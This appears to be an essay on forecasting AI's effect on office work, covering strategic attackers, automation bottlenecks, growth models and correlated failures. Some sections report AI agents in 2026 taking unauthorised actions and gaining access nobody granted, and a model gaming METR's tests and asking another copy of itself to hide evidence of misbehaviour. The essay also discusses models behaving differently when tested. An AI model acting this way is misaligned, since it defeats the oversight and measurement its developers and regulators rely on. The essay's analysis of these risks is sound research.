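The forecast itself can affect what an attacker does. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. He chooses the third, so the ranking is wrong because he read it. A less confident attacker might choose the attack the experts ranked first. The forecast would then come true even if the experts had ranked the attacks at random.

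### When the defence changes the threat

Several methods for protecting American infrastructure against terrorism have relied on this formula:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected that the formula ignores correlations among its components. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. An intelligent attacker makes these components correlated by looking for weak points, so a change in vulnerability also changes the threat.

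Suppose a warehouse owner expects one attempted burglary a year and would lose £100,000 if it succeeded. Burglars get in 50 percent of the time at the front door and would get in 40 percent of the time at the back, but so far they have all tried the front. For the same money, the owner can fit a very strong lock on the front door, which cuts a burglar's chance of success there to 10 percent, or a fairly good lock on each door, which cuts both chances to 25 percent.

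| Locks | Expected yearly loss if burglars keep using the front | Expected yearly loss if burglars choose the easier door |
|---|---|---|
| No new locks | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| One very strong lock at the front | £10,000 | £40,000 |
| A fairly good lock on each door | £25,000 | £25,000 |

An owner who trusts the old threat figures will buy the strong lock and expect to lose £10,000 a year. She will lose £40,000 instead, because the burglars will go round the back. She should have bought the two weaker locks. If the damage came from storms that always blew in from the front, the strong lock would have been the better choice, because installing it would not change where the storms hit.

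Cox's remedy is to work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that does best against that response, which means using the last column of the table. But the owner also needs to know what the burglars know. In an example from Brown and Cox, the best defence is to concentrate on protecting one of two targets if the attacker must choose blindly, and to protect both if he can find out beforehand whether his preferred attack will work.

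Timing can matter as much as place. Suppose a lock sticks open one day in ten, and a burglar succeeds 90 percent of the time on those days and 10 percent of the time on others. Someone who tests the lock on random days will correctly find an average success rate of 18 percent. But a burglar who can tell when the lock is open, and waits until then, will succeed 90 percent of the time.

### Does one difference affect everything?

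These examples suggest a broad argument against using precedents to forecast AI. Some AI systems choose their actions by considering how others will respond, but the precedents for adoption, investment, regulation and technical progress all involve passive technologies. This difference therefore affects every component of an AI forecast.

Chess programs have fitted the definition of a strategic agent for decades, but only within a game. Today's AI agents have a much wider range of actions, such as reading email, browsing the web and writing code. They can take a series of these actions towards a goal with little human intervention, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. In 2026, agents at leading AI companies took unauthorised actions several times, and pauses and official inquiries followed.

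Concealment is better evidence that a model anticipates how people will respond than getting round an obstacle, which doesn't require any such thought. METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol mentions incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Hiding evidence makes sense only if somebody might look for it. Even so, the model could have picked up the habit in training without working out what anyone would do, much as bacteria acquire resistance. Researchers could investigate this by telling a model about a rule that was not in its training. If the model is planning, it should adjust before anyone enforces the rule, whereas a habit should continue unchanged.

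Some people object to calling AI an agent. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that developers should build AI as a tool and not as a substitute for human agency. That may be good advice about what to build, but companies are already selling agents.

The machines in the historical precedents were passive, but the people around them pursued their own interests. British railway companies competed for routes, and carmakers fought safety rules. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company, not the cars, chose to do this, but regulators still had test results that did not predict emissions on the road.

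Finally, a difference can affect a component without changing it much. A heavier bridge deck needs bigger piers, but engineers can still draw on what they know about piers. So we have to look at the components of the question about office work in 2036 one at a time.

### One model, three scores

The best-documented effect is that ability becomes harder to measure. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating, and it detected more of this than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

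| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

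Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. The lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, would mean it was no advance on that model, while the highest, 270 hours, would mean the longest time horizon had been doubling about once a month. At the more usual pace of one doubling every four months, going from the lowest estimate to the highest would take about 18 months. That uncertainty would matter only moderately for a forecast about 2036 if forecasters knew the trend, but they need these measurements to work it out.

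When a model can change its score without doing the task, the model itself causes part of the measurement error, and testing it more often won't remove that part. Thermometers can also be faulty, but the weather doesn't manipulate their readings.

METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of the best existing systems. It relied on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI's capabilities. This was a reasonable use of a precedent when direct measurement had failed, but a forecaster can't then count METR's judgment as fresh evidence that the trend is continuing. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

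Cheating is not always strategic. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the instructions also affect how often it happens. However, METR observed that the model was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently during one, which would make its score less useful to employers for predicting what it will do at work.

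### What an agent changes in the other components

Investment changes least, because people who lend money for data centres care about revenue, much as people who bought railway shares cared about fares and costs. Agents could still cause expensive accidents. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that incidents like those of 2026 could easily happen in financial markets. Such an accident would have a partial precedent in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Narayanan notes that the crash led to new limits on trading, such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

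Adoption could speed up if agents redesign jobs, but it could slow down if employers have to supervise them closely. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan divides knowledge work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, which includes checking it and being accountable for it. He estimates that each is roughly a third of the work and says AI is mainly shrinking the second. If AI took over all of that part and nothing else, it would do about 33 percent of the work, too little for a "yes" in 2036. To pass half, it would also have to take over more than a quarter of the deciding and delivering. Employers most need to trust AI with those two parts, so an agent that might hide its mistakes is a bigger obstacle to a "yes" than one that makes mistakes without hiding them.

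How soon lawmakers regulate a technology depends on disasters, public anger and whether a bill is ready, and these factors apply whether or not the technology is passive. But regulators also approve drugs and aircraft on the basis of tests, which are useful because the products behave the same way whether or not an inspector is present. After Volkswagen was caught programming cars to reduce their emissions during laboratory tests, European regulators began requiring road tests as well. Regulators could similarly monitor AI systems in ordinary use, provided the systems can't easily detect the monitoring.

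Human control changes most. According to the Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel describes loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. To forecast how likely that is, we would like to count early failures. For passive products the count is fairly easy to interpret:

Detected failures = actual failures × share detected

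If a carmaker's inspections stay the same and detected faults fall by 90 percent, the cars have probably improved. If detected misbehaviour by a strategic agent falls by 90 percent, the agent could be misbehaving a tenth as often, or it could be misbehaving as often as before while inspectors catch a tenth as much of it. METR makes this point about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose open misbehaviour it found reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models appear to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

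So the argument against precedents is right about control and partly right about ability. For investment, forecasters can keep the old precedent and add the risk that the argument raises.

### Will people stay in control?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A highly capable system without access to money, machines or other people's accounts can do little harm. They would therefore limit the power AI systems acquire rather than rely on making very powerful systems harmless. The distinction is useful because people decide how much access to grant, but it becomes less useful if a system can get access nobody gave it, as some agents did in 2026.

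They also predict that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They note that some tests ask people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do willingly, so the results are weak evidence about more dangerous requests. This criticism is fair, but it also makes their prediction hard to test, because researchers can't ethically persuade people to seriously harm themselves.

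Narayanan and Kapoor argue on economic grounds that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They think safety helps explain why, among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But these are only a few companies, and car crashes are hard to hide. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that firms in many industries cut corners on safety when customers could not judge it, until regulation made the firms bear the cost. Customers and regulators would find it even harder to judge the safety of an AI system that behaves well whenever someone checks.

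*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) said that people could control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay by the same writers, is more cautious. It admits that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. It says that control is not a solved problem and will keep pace with AI only if companies invest enough in it.

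But they also argue that the incidents support their view that dangers emerge gradually, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This is evidence in their favour, and the strong public reaction suggests that institutions can respond. It is less reassuring about later systems, because the warning came partly from the agents being bad at concealment, and that may change.

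### Precedents from other agents

Others accept that agency is new for a technology but look for precedents among people and animals. Freitas-Groff compares AGI to governments and companies, which are in some sense more intelligent than any of their members. By his weighted average, such organisations control 20 percent of resources. He also warns that comparing AGI to asteroids and similar threats may understate the danger, because AGI would be an agent and so probably more damaging than an accident.

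*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, pairs thirteen possible dangers of superintelligent AI with past disasters, including cases where a stronger newcomer took over. Its author agreed in a comment that the essay would have been stronger with examples of successful defence. A list of conquests alone can't show how often newcomers fail.

Conquest is a useful precedent only for the most extreme forecasts. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men, so a small force can defeat a far larger society. But a civil war had already divided the Incas, and many local people later fought on the Spanish side. Rival companies or countries might give AI systems similar openings. Unlike Pizarro, however, AI systems depend on chips and electricity that the society supplies, and people can cut these off if they notice the danger in time.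 The comparison also applies only if the systems' goals conflict with ours, and whether they do is a large part of what a forecaster needs to find out.

Invasive species, like bacteria, spread without planning. The rabbits that spread across Australia, for example, did not anticipate fences. Invasive species may still be a fair precedent for software that copies itself and competes for computing power. An old rule of thumb in biology is that about one in ten introduced species establishes itself in the wild and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, although the real rates vary widely. Even if those rates applied to software, they would cover only systems that spread without planning.

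Armies are a better precedent for technology that can plan. A government has to give its army enough force to defeat its enemies, which is often enough to overthrow the government too. There have been several hundred coup attempts since 1950, and roughly half succeeded. Coup attempts have been much rarer in rich, stable democracies, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on institutions. But those countries are protected partly because soldiers disagree with each other and some will refuse an illegal order. Thousands of copies of one AI model might all make the same choice.

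Employees are the closest precedent for AI in offices. Employers can't watch everything their staff do, so they limit spending, audit the accounts and require a second signature on large payments. Employers can examine AI systems more thoroughly than people, for example by testing a system in the same situation a thousand times. But the prospect of losing a salary or going to prison may not deter software.

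A second signature also protects an employer less if both signers are copies of the same model. Suppose each signer misses 10 percent of false invoices. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent get past both, but if they miss the same invoices, 10 percent do. An employer could reduce this problem by having a person or another company's model do the second check.

New employees usually start with small responsibilities and gain more as they build a good record. If that precedent holds for AI, employers will hand over office work in stages, which could take years even if the systems can already do it. One way to check is to track how much money employers let AI systems spend without a person's approval, and how quickly they raise the limit.

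## Do lessons from partial automation hold for full automation?

Lessons from partial automation hold only while people still do some essential part of the work. In many past cases, machines took over some tasks and people moved to the remaining ones, sometimes in greater numbers than before. If machines take over every task, people have no tasks left to move to. History has little evidence about this situation, so forecasters must rely more on arithmetic and economic models.

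### Why machines have often created jobs

An article for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, gives an extreme example from the work of the economist James Bessen. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs grew. Cloth became much cheaper, and people bought far more of it. The total amount of work is a simple product:

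Hours of work = hours per yard × yards sold

If weaving a yard of cloth takes 2 percent of the hours it once did, total hours still grow as long as sales rise more than fiftyfold. Demand could not keep growing like that, and American textile employment fell in the twentieth century, partly because of imports, even though the looms still needed people. So partial automation doesn't guarantee jobs. But if machines do all the work, no increase in sales can create a weaving job, because each yard takes zero hours of labor.

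Bank tellers are the best-known modern case. econlife's *Creative destruction from ATMs* (2015) reports that the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. *Tellers, toil and technology* (Bessen, 2015) explains that cash machines made branches cheaper to run. An urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but 13 in 2004, and banks opened 43 percent more urban branches. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling and advising.

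These figures don't fully explain the rise. With 43 percent more branches and 13 tellers in each instead of 20, there would be 7 percent fewer urban tellers, so some of the growth must have come from elsewhere. Changes in the law during the 1990s also encouraged banks to open branches in other states. The cash machines probably did little harm to tellers' employment, but it is less clear that they increased it.

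The number of tellers fell after 2008, from about 600,000 that year to about 350,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* presents its 2018 figure of 472,000 as an increase of over 10 percent since 2000, although by 2018 the number had been falling for a decade. An increase that large would mean fewer than 430,000 tellers in 2000, which is hard to reconcile with econlife's 527,000 for 2002, so the figures probably come from different surveys.

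A likely reason is that customers could now deposit cheques and pay bills with their phones. This could replace a whole branch visit, whereas a cash machine did only some of the tasks people visited for and often stood in the branch.

Automation can also eliminate jobs in occupations other than the ones that adopt it. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, found that occupations that used computers grew faster than others, even when the work was highly routine. But they partly replaced other occupations, as when designers with page-layout software took over from typesetters. A forecast based only on the occupations that adopt the technology will therefore underestimate job losses.

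### Horses and chess players

In 1840 the United States had about 4.3 million horses and mules. By the late 1910s it had about 26 million, even though railways had already taken over most long-distance transport on land. Horses still had to pull grain to the station before a train could carry it from Chicago to New York. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over the pulling too, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) cites research that dates the tractor's gradual replacement of the farm horse to between 1910 and 1960.

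The counts are rough, and many leave out horses in cities. They may also overstate how much the railways helped horses, because the human population also grew about sixfold between 1840 and the late 1910s, so the number of horses per person hardly changed. Still, a forecaster in 1910 would have had seventy years of evidence that horse numbers could grow alongside the use of engines, and that evidence was a very poor guide to what happened over the next fifty years.

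Unlike horses, which had little to offer employers except their strength, people can learn new jobs, own machines and vote. But the ability to learn new jobs helps only if there are jobs that people can learn better than machines can.

Chess went through the same change in about two decades. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but people could still improve on computers' play. In 2005 two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament whose other entrants included a powerful specialised chess machine and grandmasters using computers. Many people took this kind of teamwork between people and computers as a model for the future of work. But chess programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a person who overruled a leading program usually chose a worse move.

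In 2005, human help was valuable enough to win tournaments. A measurement of that value would have been correct, but only for programs that still had weaknesses a person could spot.

### The arithmetic of the last task

A bottleneck is a task that nobody can yet automate and that therefore limits the output of the whole process. Suppose machines do a share b of the work, s times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole process then goes faster by this factor:

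speed-up = 1 / ((1 − b) + b/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of work automated | Machines 100 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | 1,000,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the first two rows, the speed of the machines hardly matters, because the work that people still do takes almost all the time. In the last row, the speed-up depends only on how fast the machines are. A firm that has automated 90 percent of its work and measures a speed-up of nine to ten times can't tell whether full automation would make it a hundred or a million times as fast.

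When the automated share reaches 99 percent, the machines' speed starts to make a visible difference to the overall speed-up, but a tiny error in estimating the share is enough to hide it. The speed-up is 91 whether the share is 99 percent and the machines are 1,000 times as fast, or the share is 98.9 percent and the machines are infinitely fast.

A forecaster could avoid this problem by timing the machines on the tasks they already do, but the resulting estimate would be right for full automation only if the machines were just as fast at the last few tasks. Those tasks are usually automated last because machines are bad at them.

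A threshold effect is a change in how a system behaves once a quantity, such as the share of tasks automated, passes a certain level. In this formula the change is steep rather than sudden. If machines work 1,000 times as fast as people, automating 99.9 percent of the work gives a speed-up of about 500, half the maximum. This is a new quantity rather than a new mechanism, because the term b/s was always in the formula but was too small to notice at first, like the twist in the shorter girders of the 1840s.

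### What the economic models assume

The formula assumes that tasks are combined in fixed proportions, but producers can often use more of a cheap input and less of an expensive one. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily they can do this. If σ is 0.5 and one input becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, producers will use roughly 5 percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even unlimited amounts of some tasks can't make up for a shortage of the rest. Economists call the scarce tasks "weak links".

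Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show how much depends on this number. They imagine that AI becomes infinitely productive at a group of tasks that now accounts for a share c of all costs. If everything else stays the same, total output is multiplied by:

G = (1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

About two thirds of national income goes to labour. Suppose half of that pays for mental work that a person could do remotely at a computer, so c is one third. With σ at 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, output rises by about 19 percent (their figure is 18). With σ at 0.5 it rises by 50 percent, at 0.75 it more than triples, and at 1 it becomes infinite.

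The 19 percent figure seems too low even if σ is right, because it leaves out workers moving to the remaining tasks. If all the displaced office workers moved to the other jobs and did them equally well, the same model would give an increase of roughly 48 percent. That would be a large one-off gain, but spread over 15 years it would add only about 2.6 percentage points a year to growth.

Aghion and colleagues use a similar model to study growth over time. If σ is below 1 and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy can grow steadily while the automated share approaches 100 percent. In their example, workers still receive about two thirds of income. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their money on them, as happened with food, and most spending goes to whatever still requires human labor.

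In this model, growth explodes only if machines take over every task. Explosive growth means that the growth rate keeps rising, in some versions so fast that output becomes infinite by a certain date. (An infinite result means that the model has left out some limit.) However, full automation isn't necessary if σ is exactly 1. In one example, automating half the tasks in both production and research is enough, provided that new ideas raise output strongly.

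*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how automation affects wages. It ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assumes that machines can do steadily harder tasks over time. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse to what an equivalent machine would earn. If there are always harder tasks, and enough of them, wages may rise forever. The simulations set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.5.

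| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, while output grows by about 2% a year |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, after which many hard tasks remain | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

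Wages can collapse even while some tasks can be done only by people. This happens when machines can do so many tasks that the rest can't keep everyone busy. Some people then have to compete with machines, and that competition sets the wage for everyone. In the simulated economy, machines can do 61 percent of tasks at the start, and wages would collapse at 82 percent if the stock of machines didn't grow. A larger stock raises that threshold, so wages depend on how fast investment adds machines compared with how fast automation spreads to new tasks.

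The result for endless hard tasks is also fragile. If the model includes a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after 25, even though the hard tasks never run out.

In these simulations, output grows by 18 percent a year once machines do everything. That rate depends on the assumption that £100 of machines, working without people, would produce £50 of output a year. If they produced only £30, the same formula would give growth of 8 percent. We can't tell from history which figure is closer to the truth, because machines have never run an economy by themselves.

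### Futures that look alike for 75 years

Jones and Tonetti, who try to tie their model to history, estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, American private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its later growth in productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used). This is because machines improve at a given task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, so growth comes mainly from automating more tasks.

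This history relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines had taken over, because nobody kept records. That is a weak point, and the researchers themselves call the measurement "heroic." If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then run the model forward in two versions, both with σ at 0.3. In the first, machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, and growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In the second, all machines improve as fast as computers have. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The second version starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, well above the American economy's usual rate, so it is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast.

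The slower version contains the most useful result for forecasters. Growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but if 3 percent of tasks are left to people forever, growth eventually falls to about the rate at which people themselves improve, assumed to be 0.5 percent a year. Yet the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so even perfect data on growth up to 2100 wouldn't be enough to tell which future was coming.

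Asterisk Magazine uses the paper as an example of why economic models don't settle the argument, since the same model can produce ordinary or explosive growth. That criticism is fair if we want a single forecast, but the model narrows the disagreement to how fast machines improve, how easily producers can substitute one task for another, and whether any essential tasks will always need people.

### More code, few extra releases

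Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and record each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a developer who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

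Developers who used every kind of tool, including agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 percent more commits (saved batches of changes). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases (versions that users can install). People still had to review the code, decide what to include and prepare it for publication. Under the bottleneck formula, releases would rise 30 percent if AI did about 23 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest as before.

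The researchers estimate a σ of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume. They also found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. This suggests that users' attention is another bottleneck, or it may just mean that many of the extra apps are bad.

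The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the measured increase may come from people who were about to start a busy period. The researchers checked for this in several ways, including by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They could not see most of the software that companies write for internal use.

Newer tools have not yet eased the bottleneck much. The earliest tools, which only suggested code as people typed, raised commits by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent. The full set of tools raised commits five times as much but releases only three times as much. But these results, like those of the 2005 chess tournaments, measure how well AI combines with human work while that work is still necessary, so they can't show what would happen if AI also reviewed the code and handled the releases.

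### Could people remain the bottleneck?

Many tasks look likely to need people for a long time. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly person with dementia through a confused night. Some of these are hard to automate because robots are clumsy, and building robots takes time and materials. Others are jobs that people may want a person to do. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages rising even when machines can do everything. Chess supports their argument, since fans still pay to watch human champions who would lose to a chess program on a phone.

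Moll and Imas use similar points to argue against double-digit growth within 15 years. They expect people to keep spending on messy jobs, on services valued for the human relationship and on things that need scarce materials. That can slow growth a lot. If an automated industry receives 10 percent of all spending and grows by 30 percent a year, it adds 3 percentage points to the economy's growth. If falling prices shrink its share of spending to 2 percent, the same growth adds only 0.6 points. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so they could be right even if full automation eventually happens.

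In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links could also make AI's dangers arrive sooner than its benefits. An AI that is superhuman only at programming may do little for growth, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system, and breaking one essential link can stop everything that depends on it.

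The strongest disagreement is about timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor praises Jones for taking powerful AI seriously but thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows, and so expects annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. If AI systems could design robots and run the factories that build them, they might soon automate physical work. That is possible, but factories, mines and power stations have always taken years to build, and a forecaster who expects 30 percent growth needs a reason to think this will change.

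Others object that total growth is the wrong thing to watch. Coey (2025) points out that large parts of the economy could change radically, and living standards could rise a lot, even if overall growth is slow. The tractor changed a great deal, even though farming now makes up a tiny share of rich economies. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey traces much of the dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

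One kind of work can be fully automated before the whole economy is, and the precedents from partial automation stop applying to that work once its last task is automated. Chess reached that point while most human work went on as before. AI could do the same with invoices, translation or AI research long before it could care for the elderly.

The answer to the question about office work in 2036 could be "yes" without full automation. If AI did 60 percent of today's computer work and people did the rest, precedents such as the bank tellers would still help us estimate what happened to those people's jobs. The precedents would be much less useful for predicting whether AI will go from 60 percent to 100.

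An employer can check how close a job is to the threshold by repeating the comparison that chess players made. For example, she could give the same invoices to the AI alone and to the AI with a clerk who can overrule it, then count the errors. If the clerk's changes still improve the results, the old lessons about people and machines working together probably apply. If they no longer help, the AI can do the work without the clerk, who may still keep the job because the law requires or customers want a person to be responsible.

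## When do the parts interact too strongly to be forecast separately?

When forecasting AI a year or two ahead, a forecaster can usually judge the parts separately, because most of the links between them take longer than that to have much effect. By 2036, those links have time to change the answer. One factor may move several parts together, the parts may feed back on one another, or people may change their behaviour when conditions change, breaking an old regularity.

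### One hidden factor

Suppose a "yes" on office work in 2036 needs all five components to go a certain way, and a forecaster gives each a 50 percent chance. If the components are independent, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent.

Now suppose that all five depend on whether AI systems become reliable enough to work unsupervised. There is a 50 percent chance that they do, in which case each component has a 90 percent chance of going the required way. Otherwise each has a 10 percent chance. Every component still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of all five is now:

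0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

A "yes" is now about ten times as likely, although no component forecast has changed. Checking the components one at a time would not reveal the mistake, because each 50 percent forecast is correct.

A better check is to ask the forecaster how much her adoption forecast would change if she learned that investment had held up. It should stay at 50 percent if the two are independent, but in this example it should rise to 82 percent.

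The hidden factor also raises the chance that none of the five turns out as required, from 3 percent to 30. This matters for safeguards, because backups are useless if they all fail together.

### Bonds that defaulted together

Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit rating agencies made this kind of mistake with securities built from mortgages and other loans. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain it with two bonds that each have a 10 percent chance of default. A bank pools them and sells a "senior" claim that pays out unless both default. If p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between defaults, the risk to the senior claim is:

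P(both) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The risk is 1 percent if the bonds are independent and 10 percent if they are perfectly correlated. A correlation of only 0.2 raises it from 1 percent to 2.8 percent.

Banks did this with much larger pools. In a simulation by Coval and colleagues, each of 100 bonds qualifies for a rating just below investment grade, but claims on 88 percent of the pool qualify for the top rating, AAA. That result depends on correctly estimating how likely the bonds are to default together. The agencies' experience came from rating companies one at a time, which didn't require them to know whether different companies would default together. They therefore had a good precedent for rating individual bonds, but much less evidence about how the bonds would behave as a pool.

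When house prices fell across the United States, borrowers in many places defaulted at once. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31 percent of the claims it had rated on pools of asset-backed securities, and 14 percent of those it had originally rated AAA. A downgrade isn't a default, but Fitch's historical estimate was that only 0.19 percent of AAA corporate bonds default within ten years.

Besides misjudging correlation, the agencies could be wrong about how often individual loans would default and how much lenders would recover, and pooling magnified those mistakes too. Benmelech and Dlugosz say one of the main causes was reliance on models that ignored economy-wide correlation, though they call their evidence for this anecdotal.

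### Three control rods

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 tried to estimate how often the core of an American power reactor would melt. That had never happened in a commercial reactor, so MIT professor Norman Rasmussen and his team split the accident into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve, and combined their probabilities.

The team knew that parts could fail together, but had trouble estimating how likely that was. For example, it estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which slide into the core to shut down the reactor, would all fail. The chance that one rod would fail was about 1 in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If all three fail in 1 percent of the cases where one does, the chance is 1 in a million. The team treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean,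 which is 1 in a billion.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They thought that the lower bound was absurd and that nothing justified placing the answer midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the same bounds gives about 1 in 2 million, 500 times as high as the logarithmic midpoint.

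The study's figure for the whole shutdown system seems to have been much less wrong. In 659 reactor-years of experience, operators had found one shutdown system that didn't work, during a test in Germany. From that single case, Lewis and colleagues estimated that the risk of failure was four to five times the study's figure.

Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for a core melt was too high or too low. The study had dealt badly with failures that share a common cause, but it had also not accounted for operators improvising during an accident. They were sure only that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The power industry's research institute was less critical. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the study was probably too pessimistic, and if it was too optimistic, it was by a factor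 of less than four.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the Lewis findings in January 1979. Its own history quotes an official who recalled that this "had a chilling effect on the staff". Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The Reactor Safety Study had named small leaks and human error as important risks, and the accident involved both. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with identifying the weaknesses that led to the accident. So splitting the problem into parts was useful for finding where an accident might start, even though the estimate of total risk was unreliable.

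### When people change their behaviour

A forecaster can sometimes find a common cause in records that go back far enough, but they help less when people respond to conditions that the records don't cover.

In 1961 American consumer prices rose by 1 percent and unemployment was 6.7 percent. By 1969 inflation had risen to 5.5 percent and unemployment had fallen to 3.5 percent. It looked as if a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But one reason for the pattern was that prices were rising faster than workers had expected when they agreed their wages, which made it cheap to hire them. Once workers expected inflation, they asked for higher wages and the advantage disappeared. In 1975 inflation was 9.1 percent and unemployment was 8.5 percent. (A jump in oil prices had pushed both up, so expectations explain only part of the change.)

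In 1976 Robert Lucas turned this into a general criticism of economic forecasting. People act on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect. A relationship that economists measured under the old policy may therefore fail under the new one, however much data they have.

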